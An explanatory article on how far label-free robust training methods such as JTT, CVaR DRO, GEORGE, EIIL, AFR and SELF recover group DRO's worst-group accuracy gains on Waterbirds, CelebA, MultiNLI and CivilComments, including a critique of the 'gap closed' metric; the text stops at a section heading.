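# How far label-free robust training closes the gap to group DRO with known group labels

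## What is being compared, and what does closing the gap mean?

A classifier can be right almost all the time and still fail on one recognisable part of its data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. On new pictures, weighted to the same proportions, the model was right 97.3% of the time, but on its worst combination of bird and background it was right only 60.0% of the time. The model was relying partly on the background, which usually matches the bird but is misleading when it doesn't, as in a picture of a gull in front of a bamboo forest.

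The background here is a *spurious feature*, an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but not in every group. A *group* is a subset of the data on which researchers measure accuracy separately. It is usually one combination of class label and attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, but fairness studies on tabular data often use a demographic category alone. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest test accuracy on any group, 60.0% in this case.

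Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does little to prevent this because it minimizes the average loss, and a group with 1% of the examples contributes little to that average. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of the worst group. It does much better than ERM on the standard benchmarks, but it needs a group label for every training example, which means recording the background of every photograph or every demographic identity that a comment mentions. *Label-free methods* are meant to provide the same benefit using only class labels. Researchers usually judge them by how much of group DRO's advantage over ERM they recover.

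### The group DRO objective

Write ℓ for the loss on one example, θ for the model's parameters and n_g for the number of training examples in group g. ERM chooses θ to minimize the mean of ℓ over the whole training set. Group DRO chooses θ to minimize the largest of the group means:

max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) × the sum of ℓ(x, y; θ) over the examples (x, y) in g ]

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from the broader aim of doing well on any test set that mixes the known groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss, and it is enough to keep that loss low. Training uses the group labels only to find better parameters, and the model does not receive them at test time.

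Group DRO keeps a weight for each group during training. At each step it draws a group at random and an example from that group, then multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss. It rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups whose loss stays high therefore come to dominate the updates. An older algorithm trained at each iteration on only the group with the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. They also proved that their more gradual version converges for convex losses, but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

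### Why group DRO needs regularization

On a large network, the group DRO objective may change nothing. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so the loss is close to zero in every group. The average and worst-group losses are then both near zero, and a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. Poor performance on the rare group appears only on new data.

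Sagawa and colleagues got large gains across their datasets only when they stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They did this in two ways. One was an ℓ2 penalty, a charge on large parameter values, at a thousand to ten thousand times its usual strength. The other was early stopping, after one to three passes through the data. Besides the bird pictures (Waterbirds) they used a set of celebrity faces (CelebA) and a set of sentence pairs (MultiNLI). Their worst-group test accuracies, in percent, with ERM before the stroke and group DRO after it, were:

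| | Standard training | Strong ℓ2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | no benefit | 66.0 / 77.7 |

CelebA fits the paper's argument clearly, since ERM and group DRO tie exactly under standard training. Waterbirds fits it less well, because group DRO was already 16.9 points ahead without extra regularization. Regularization does not fix ERM's poor worst-group accuracy, and lowers it much further on the two image datasets. This happens because a model that minimizes average loss but can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on the rare group first.

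The group DRO figures that later papers quote come from a further round of tuning, which also used group labels. Small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and test, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√n_g, which is larger for smaller groups, to each group's loss. This makes training put more emphasis on fitting the small groups. With the strong ℓ2 penalty in place, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. They then searched over penalty strengths and stopping points, choosing by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM.

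### Four benchmarks

Comparisons on images and text lean heavily on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | a negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation word |
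| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | depends on the grouping |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) swaps the names of the two kinds of bird and of the two backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, which makes the scores on rare groups less noisy. It also makes the benchmark easier than most real projects, where the validation data would be as imbalanced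 as the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would then be harder.

The correlations in the other three datasets occur naturally. In CelebA, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest. Negation is therefore a strong shortcut, but only about 7% of pairs contain a negation word.

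CivilComments is the awkward dataset because, in all the versions described here, group DRO trains on different groups from those on which it is scored. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that set the task, scores a model on 16 groups, one for each combination of toxicity label (toxic or non-toxic) and identity (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). The groups overlap, since a comment may mention several identities, and many comments belong to none of them. Because group DRO was not built for overlapping groups, Liu and colleagues trained it on four coarse ones, formed by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity. Idrissi and colleagues count 12,731 comments in the smallest of these, the toxic comments that mention no identity. *WILDS* instead split the comments by toxicity and mention of Black identity. *Change is Hard*, by Yang, Zhang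 and colleagues (2023), uses a version with 148,304 training comments, whose smallest group has 1,003. In *WILDS*, group DRO's lead over plain class balancing was less than a point.

### Who has the group labels

"Label-free" describes the training data only. A method also has settings, such as the learning rate and the stopping point, and somebody has to choose them by a score on validation data. If that score is worst-group accuracy, the validation examples need group labels. Yang and colleagues accordingly separate three situations:

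- Group labels in training and validation. This is where group DRO normally works.
- Group labels in validation only. Most published results for label-free methods belong here, including those of Liu and colleagues, whose method JTT ("just train twice") trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first one got wrong.
- No group labels anywhere. Yang and colleagues regard this as the hardest and most realistic situation.

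Labelling only the standard validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, reduces the labelling work by a factor of four to eight. Someone must still know in advance which attribute is spurious. On Waterbirds, even an unlabelled validation set helps somewhat, because its makers balanced the backgrounds within each class.

Some methods do not fit this scheme well. DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps the features of an ordinary ERM network and refits only the last layer, usually on validation examples with group labels. It needs no group labels in the training set, but it still trains on group labels, so the results table of *SAGE* (2026) puts it in the same class as group DRO. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks labels used only for tuning separately from labels used in training, which is the more useful distinction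 for reading a comparison.

Results listed under "GroupDRO" may also have been obtained without group labels. When Yang and colleagues withhold group labels from training, group DRO uses the classes as its groups and minimizes the loss of the worst class. Their table for the setting without any group labels still has a row called "GroupDRO", with 73.1% on Waterbirds. That is a label-free result and doesn't measure how well group DRO performs with known groups.

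### The gap closed

With worst-group accuracy throughout, the measure is

gap closed = (method − ERM) / (group DRO − ERM)

Suppose ERM reaches 60% accuracy on its worst group, group DRO reaches 90%, and a label-free method reaches 81%. The label-free method gains 21 of the 30 points between ERM and group DRO, so it closes 70% of the gap. A method that matches ERM closes none of the gap, and one that does worse than ERM gets a negative score.

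The measure is useful for readers who want one number for several datasets, but it becomes unstable when ERM and group DRO score close together. Idrissi and colleagues reran the Waterbirds comparison with 50 combinations of settings for each method and five runs of each combination. ERM reached 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and group DRO 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The gap is 1.6 points, less than half the standard deviation of group DRO's score. JTT reached 85.6% and so closed 6% of the gap. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, JTT reached 86.7% on the same dataset, between 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO, and closed 75%. JTT's accuracy differs by only 1.1 points between the two papers. A difference of that size changes the share of the gap closed by 6 percentage points when the gap is 18.8 points, as in the original paper, and by 69 when it is 1.6 points. The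 gap shrank mainly because ERM did much better in the rerun. If group DRO had scored one standard deviation lower in the rerun, it would have finished below ERM, and the formula would have given a negative score to every method that improved on ERM.

The problem is worse when the numbers come from different papers, as they often do. Liu and colleagues trained their own ERM models but took the group DRO figures for three of their four datasets from Sagawa and colleagues. If they had used Sagawa and colleagues' ERM score (63.7%) instead of their own, JTT would have closed 83% of the gap on Waterbirds. Borrowing is still common. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers. This saves a lot of computing, but it means that one well-tuned result from 2020 is still used to calculate the gap in much newer papers.

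A different problem arises when authors average over datasets. Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes 75% of the gap on average, and their table gives the pieces:

| | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | JTT's gain / full gap | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 14.1 / 18.8 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 33.9 / 41.7 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 48% |
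| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 11.9 / 12.5 | 95% |

The mean of the four percentages is 75%. Averaging the gains and the gaps first and then dividing gives 16.15 over 20.7, or 78%. The first calculation weights every dataset equally, so a dataset with a tiny gap can change the result a lot. The second weights each dataset by the size of its gap, and CelebA accounts for half of the total gap. Both are valid, and the three-point difference hardly matters here, but they can differ much more when a gap is as small as the 1.6 points above. Such a percentage is safe to use only alongside the underlying accuracies, and it leaves out average accuracy, which on MultiNLI was 78.6% for JTT and 82.4% for ERM.

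### Group DRO as an oracle

Liu and colleagues call group DRO an oracle that "upper bounds" what one might expect of methods without group labels in training. "Oracle" is a fair term, since group DRO uses the group label of every training example and the other methods don't. But the upper bound is an expectation that no theorem guarantees. Group DRO minimizes a loss on the training data, while the benchmark measures accuracy on the test data. The finished classifier takes no group label as input, so a label-free method could arrive at the same parameters or better ones. A label-free method can therefore close more than 100% of the gap, and such a result need not be an error.

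Other methods that use group labels sometimes score higher than group DRO. In the runs by Idrissi and colleagues, discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 89.1% on Waterbirds. This closed 225% of the gap, although the difference from group DRO is well within the noise. *SAGE* lists DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds and group DRO at 89.9%, with group DRO slightly ahead on CelebA. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a method that beats group DRO on a copy of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The ranking is not settled, since group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than DFR did in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

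Group DRO's score also depends on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained it on the same data under different groupings. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline, and others lowered it below. Sagawa and colleagues tested a milder change on CelebA, replacing the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. This increased the number of groups from 4 to 64. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% that ERM reached with the same penalty.

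## How can a method help a group it cannot see?

Label-free methods need a substitute for the missing group labels, and nearly all of them take it from the behaviour of a model trained on the same data. A model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds pictured on land, so a high loss or a wrong prediction is a hint that an example belongs to a neglected group. But a blurred photograph or a wrong class label also produces a high loss, and the methods differ largely in how they handle such examples.

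### Minimizing the loss of the worst fraction

The oldest approach protects every subset of the training data above a certain size, without trying to find the groups, in the expectation that the groups of interest are among those subsets. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered an online service, such as a speech recognizer, that works poorly for a minority of its users. Those users leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who remain. The operator knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimized the worst expected loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution.

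The version that appears most often in comparisons with group DRO is CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It has one setting, a fraction α between 0 and 1. With n training examples, it chooses the parameters θ to minimize

max over weights q of [ the sum of q_i × ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) over all examples i ], where the q_i are non-negative, sum to 1, and are each at most 1/(αn)

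Under ERM every example has weight 1/n, so the cap allows an example at most 1/α times its usual weight. The weighted loss is largest when the αn examples with the highest loss each get the full 1/(αn) and the rest get zero, so the objective is the average loss of the worst fraction α of the training set. In practice, training gives weight to the highest-loss examples in each small batch, updates the model, and repeats with new losses on the next batch. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave algorithms for this whose computation does not depend on the size of the training set, with guarantees for convex losses. Liu and colleagues adapted their code for the comparison with JTT.

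If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the CVaR objective is an upper bound on the training loss of every group, even when the groups are unknown. To see why, take any group with m examples, where m is at least αn. Its mean loss cannot exceed the mean of the m highest losses in the whole training set. That mean cannot exceed the mean of the αn highest losses, which is the CVaR objective, because the extra losses it includes are no higher than those αn. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) state the bound in this form in *Alpha and Prejudice* and show that it is at least as tight as the one Hashimoto and colleagues used.

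An upper bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose a group of 50 examples has a mean loss of 1, while the 50 hardest examples in the dataset are bad photographs from every group, with a mean loss of 5. Minimizing the bound then mostly means reducing the loss on those photographs. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tighter when the loss varies much more between groups than within them.

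Someone also has to choose α. Li and colleagues point out that a survey can estimate a group's share without recording anyone's membership. Each respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads lets a second toss decide the answer. If a fraction β of the answers are "female", the estimated share of women is 2β − 1/2. For example, if 30% of the answers are "female", the estimate is 10%. Researchers using the standard benchmarks usually tune α instead. Liu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and on CelebA also the smallest group's actual share, 0.00852. Worst-group validation accuracy was highest with 0.2 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on MultiNLI and CivilComments, and 0.00852 on CelebA.

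These choices mostly remove the guarantee. With α = 0.2 on Waterbirds, the bound covers only groups of at least 959 examples, so it excludes the 56 waterbirds on land. Setting α to their true share would restore the bound, but then only 56 of the 4,795 images would count in the objective at any moment. Li and colleagues cite this shortage of examples as a reason CVaR DRO with a small α yields poor models.

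### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Another family of methods trains one model to fail and a second to make up for its failures, relying on the order in which networks learn features. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. When the task was to name the digit, accuracy on test images without the correlation was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without it. When the task was to name the colour, the figures were 99.97% and 100%. They concluded that a spurious feature hurts only if it is easier to learn than the real one. In the harmful case, the loss on examples that fit the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell, so the exceptions can be recognised early in training by their higher loss.

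Their method, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already gets right have more influence than usual, and it settles further into whatever it learned first. The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example carries the weight

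W = (loss under the biased network) / (loss under the biased network + loss under the second network)

Suppose the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on two images. The biased network gives it 0.95 on the first, a landbird in a forest, so that image gets a weight of 0.07. It gives 0.1 on the second, a landbird at sea, so that image gets a weight of 0.77. The weights change at every step as both networks learn, which Liu and colleagues regard as a source of instability.

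JTT, their own method, separates the two jobs in time. In the first stage it trains an ordinary model for T epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, the error set E. In the second stage it trains a new model from the beginning to minimize

λ × (sum of the losses over E) + (sum of the losses over all other examples)

The implementation includes λ copies of each member of E in every epoch and one copy of every other example. With λ = 1, the result is ERM.

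The stopping time T determines which examples end up in E. If the first model trains too little, it gets so many examples wrong that E carries no information about groups. If it trains too long, it fits every example and E becomes empty, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 epochs and fell outside that range. The first model there also uses Sagawa and colleagues' very strong ℓ2 penalty, which makes ERM less accurate on the rare group. This is useful here because the first model's mistakes are used to detect that group.

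### What JTT's error set contains

Liu and colleagues later examined the error sets using the group labels, which they had not used in training. For the group on which ERM does worst, they measured recall (the share of the group that enters the error set) and precision (the share of the error set that belongs to the group). Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data.

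| | ERM's worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data | Enrichment | Tuned T and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | 60, 100 |
| CelebA | blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | 1, 50 |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 2, 6 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 | 2, 6 |

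On Waterbirds a recall of 87.5% means that 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land enter the error set. If those 49 are 19.1% of it, the set has about 257 members. The enrichment figures for the other groups allow a rough reconstruction of the rest, and of the sample that the second model trains on when λ is 100:

| | Training examples | In the error set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
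| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73% | 13% |

In the first row, 49 of the group's birds count 100 times each and the other 7 count once, which makes 4,907 entries. The whole sample has 257 × 100 + 4,538 = 30,238 entries, so the group's share is about 16%. Upweighting reduces the share of landbirds among birds on land from 98% to about 44%, which makes the background nearly useless for predicting the type of bird when the second model is trained. A precision of 19% is therefore enough for JTT, even though about four in five members of the error set come from other groups.

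More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background correctly indicates their class. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds and the first model tends to misclassify the rarer class. Removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. A possible reason is that upweighting would then leave roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water against 7,000 landbirds on water, so a water background would point to a landbird, reversing the original correlation.

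A related experiment used the true group labels to upweight only the birds on the wrong background. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, and the equivalent on CelebA reached 57.2%, compared with JTT's 81.1%. Upweighting exactly the examples that break the correlation worked less well than upweighting JTT's noisy error set, which also corrected the balance between the classes.

The particular birds in the error set seem to matter little. When Liu and colleagues swapped every member for a random example of the same group, accuracy went from 86.7% to 86%. Accuracy dropped significantly in another test, where they replaced only the members whose background matches the bird, drawing the replacements at random from all such training examples. But this swap changed the mix of groups, because nearly all the matching birds in the error set are waterbirds, whereas 77% of those in the training set are landbirds.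 Both results fit the view that accuracy depends on the mix of groups, though the evidence comes from one small dataset.

The mechanism varies across datasets, and on CivilComments it amounts to class balancing. Every toxic group is enriched about 8.5-fold in the error set, and every non-toxic group is almost absent. Toxic comments make up 11.3% of the data, so an error set that held all of them and nothing else would enrich every toxic group 8.8-fold. The actual figures are close to that, as one would expect if the first model labelled nearly everything non-toxic. The error set is then nearly a list of the toxic comments, and a λ of 6 raises their share to over 40%. Liu and colleagues remark that plain class balancing does comparably well on this dataset.

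MultiNLI is the weak case. Its worst group has 1,992 training examples (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*), so a recall of 67.1% and a precision of 2.2% imply an error set of about 61,000 pairs, or nearly 30% of the training data. With λ = 6, the group's share of the training weight rises only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. The first model errs on many kinds of sentence pairs, so its errors give little information about negation, and a larger λ would mostly add weight to pairs that are hard for other reasons.

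### Why a fixed set beats a moving one

CVaR DRO and JTT both put extra weight on examples with a high loss, yet CVaR DRO gains much less over ERM. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to when each method selects those examples. JTT selects them once, using a model whose training was stopped early, and keeps the set fixed, whereas CVaR DRO reselects them at each step using the current model. Once the model improves on waterbirds on land, their loss drops and other examples replace them in the worst fraction, so the model can get worse on those waterbirds again.

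CVaR DRO's training on Waterbirds fits this account. The share of waterbirds on land in its high-loss set fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% in JTT's error set. At some points the high-loss set contained as few as 20% of the group. On CelebA, the high-loss set was too small. It had a slightly higher share of blond men than JTT's error set, but with α = 0.00852 it could hold only about 1,400 images, so it included 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT. On MultiNLI, the worst group's presence in the high-loss set declined steadily during training.

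To test the explanation, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR DRO. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, but then recomputed the error set from the second model every K epochs, retuning all other settings for each K.

| Epochs between updates (K) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

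Updating the set frequently lowers the score by more than ten points. The trend is not smooth, since updating every 10 epochs did better than updating every 20. The best score is above the 86.7% of standard JTT, which never updates the set. So the set can change during training, as long as it stays fixed long enough for the model to learn from it. Liu and colleagues say they have no theory of why this matters so much.

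Timing is probably not the only problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, applied distributionally robust methods, including CVaR, to large real tasks and found that they performed poorly and were unstable. They identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause and changed the objective to prevent overfitting to outliers. Waterbirds is known to contain mislabelled birds, which are natural candidates for the worst fraction. Li and colleagues question whether loss measures importance at all, because an example can have a large loss but a zero gradient, and giving such an example more weight changes nothing. They instead weight each example by how closely its gradient agrees with the gradient of the worst fraction's loss.

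### Inferring the groups first

Without group labels, one can try to guess them and run group DRO on the guesses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) does this by clustering. Its method, GEORGE, trains an ordinary ERM model and takes its features, the activations just before the final layer. It reduces the features to fewer dimensions and clusters them separately within each class. It then trains a new model using group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

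Clusters should exist because a network's prediction depends only on its features. If two kinds of waterbird had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. So if its accuracy differs between them, their features must differ too, and a larger gap in accuracy means the features are easier to separate. Sohoni and colleagues also proved that, if each hidden subgroup is a separate Gaussian in the right feature space, a version of their method with probabilistic group labels needs asymptotically no more data than group DRO with the true labels.

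Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small groups even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters by an automatic score, splits the clusters further to find small ones, and discards splits that look spurious. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 91% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up about 19% of that cluster. The cluster is again far from a clean group, but these birds are only 5% of their class, so they count for much more when group DRO treats the cluster as a group.

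On CelebA, the best cluster of ERM features for blond men had a recall of 88% but a precision of only 14%. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image model, precision rose to 93%, recall fell to 68%, and the final model nearly matched group DRO. The pretrained features did worse than the ERM features on their other datasets, so the features have to suit the problem, and the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

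Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought to label. In a dataset of skin lesions, most runs split the benign images that had no coloured patch into two clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. GEORGE also uses its clusters for model selection, choosing the stopping point by the worst cluster's validation accuracy, so it needs no group labels at any stage.

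Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for a split of the data that exposes the first model's shortcut. Their method, EIIL, uses a test from research on invariant learning, which assumes that the training data come in several "environments". If a model relies on the bird, then among the pictures it gives a 95% probability of showing a landbird, the proportion that really are landbirds should be the same in every environment. If it relies on the background, that proportion will depend on how often birds and backgrounds match in each environment.

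EIIL uses the test to find environments. It holds a reference model fixed, usually one trained by ERM, and gives each training example an adjustable probability of belonging to environment 1 or environment 2. It then adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model fail the test as badly as possible. It measures failure by how much the loss within an environment would change if the model's outputs were rescaled. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model that uses only the background, the worst split separates the examples whose background agrees with the label from the rest. Finally, EIIL trains a new model on the two environments, with group DRO or with a method that penalizes differences between them. On Waterbirds, most of the birds on the wrong background ended up in the same environment.

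For the larger CivilComments dataset, Creager and colleagues used a shortcut that sorts examples by the reference model's confidence. This produced two environments, one with the examples the reference model got right and the other with those it got wrong. EIIL and JTT therefore start from the same kind of partition here. JTT upweights the errors by a fixed factor, while group DRO keeps adjusting the weights of the two environments according to their losses.

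EIIL also shows most clearly that error-based methods can detect a shortcut only if their first model relies on it. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in a digit task with colour as the spurious feature. With more than 20% wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the reference model learned colour, and EIIL did as well as or better than a method given hand-made environments. With fewer than 10% wrong, the reference model learned shape, ERM performed well, and EIIL failed. When the reference model was hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

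### Reweighting held-out examples

JTT has to limit the training of its first model because a fully trained network makes no errors on its own training data. The gap between groups reappears on held-out data, and last-layer methods use this gap. They also avoid most of the computation because their second stage refits only one linear layer.

AFR (automatic feature reweighting), from Qiu and colleagues, puts aside 20% of the training set and trains an ordinary ERM model to convergence on the other 80%. It then runs the model on the held-out part and records p̂_i, the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example i. Each held-out example receives the weight

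μ_i = β_(y_i) × exp(−γ p̂_i) / [ the sum of β_(y_j) × exp(−γ p̂_j) over all held-out examples j ]

where β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. Finally AFR refits the last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from the original layer.

The setting γ controls how much extra weight a poorly predicted example gets. At γ = 0 only β remains, so the method just balances the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example whose true class the model gave a probability of 0.05 weighs about 52 times as much as one of the same class at 0.95. On Waterbirds, this value gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. The two minority groups get 46% of it, although they make up only 5% of the images. Because the weights change gradually, AFR has no equivalent of JTT's sensitive stopping time, and it improved on ERM on Waterbirds for every γ from 0 to 30.

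On CelebA, any weight that AFR gives to badly predicted blond people goes mostly to women, because blond women have the second-lowest accuracy of any group and outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1. JTT probably has the same limit. Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better formula would help by training a neural network to produce the most balanced weights it could from the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network could not balance the groups either. Refitting the last layer with weights computed from the true groups reached 86% on the worst group, so the features were good enough and what AFR lacked was information about group membership.

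SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), from LaBonte and colleagues, adjusts the ERM model's last layer on a small number of held-out examples, with the classes balanced, whereas AFR weights all the held-out examples. Two versions of SELF select the n examples on which a model's prediction differs most from the true label, which makes them similar to JTT. The other two select the n examples on which the finished network differs most from either an early-stopped copy or the same network with some of its last-layer inputs randomly switched off. Measuring disagreement between models requires no labels, so these two versions need class labels only for the examples they select, sometimes as few as 20.

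LaBonte and colleagues give two reasons for preferring disagreement to error. First, it doesn't matter which model is more biased. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early-stopped model was better, contrary to what JTT assumes. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the two models disagree more on minority examples in either case. Second, misclassified examples can be too hard to be useful. On MultiNLI, a last layer adjusted on such examples still got all of them wrong.

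How much the selection contributes is less certain. LaBonte and colleagues also ran SELF on randomly chosen examples. On CivilComments, random choice scored 80.5% and selection by disagreement with an early-stopped model scored 79.1%, a difference well within the noise. Random choice did nearly as well on Waterbirds, where the held-out images came from the validation set and the backgrounds were already balanced within each class. Selection helped more clearly on MultiNLI, scoring 70.7% against 65.0% for random choice, although scores varied widely between runs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later attributed the gains of AFR and class-balanced retraining mainly to the better group balance that these methods' weighting happens to produce.

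## How much of the gap do the methods' own papers report closing?

We start with JTT because later researchers keep comparing their methods with its published results. Liu and colleagues compared JTT with CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, tuning every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in percent. The last row gives the mean of the four shares of the gap closed.

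| | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 70.2 / 80.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |
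| Mean gap closed | 0% | 21% | 34% | 75% | 100% |

JTT closes between 48% of the gap, on MultiNLI, and 95%, on CivilComments. The older methods close much less overall. CVaR DRO ranges from 1% on MultiNLI to 41% on CelebA. Learning from Failure closes 72% on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy is only 3.9 points below JTT's, but 11% on CivilComments, where it trails JTT by 10.5 points, the widest margin on any dataset. However, JTT's error set on CivilComments does little more than rebalance the classes, and without that dataset the average share of the gap that JTT closes falls to 68%.

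JTT also has lower average accuracy than ERM, by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments, a mean of 4.2. Liu and colleagues call this drop modest, but the mean drop for group DRO is only 2.8 points. On the first three datasets, JTT improves worst-group accuracy less than group DRO does and loses more average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report closing 75% of the gap in their revised paper of September 2021, but 85% in the abstract on the conference's website. Both figures cover four image and text tasks, and neither version explains the change. Neither way of averaging the revised accuracies gives 85%, so some of the underlying accuracies probably changed as well. The 75% figure is the better one to quote because readers can recompute it.

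### Claims from 2022 to 2024

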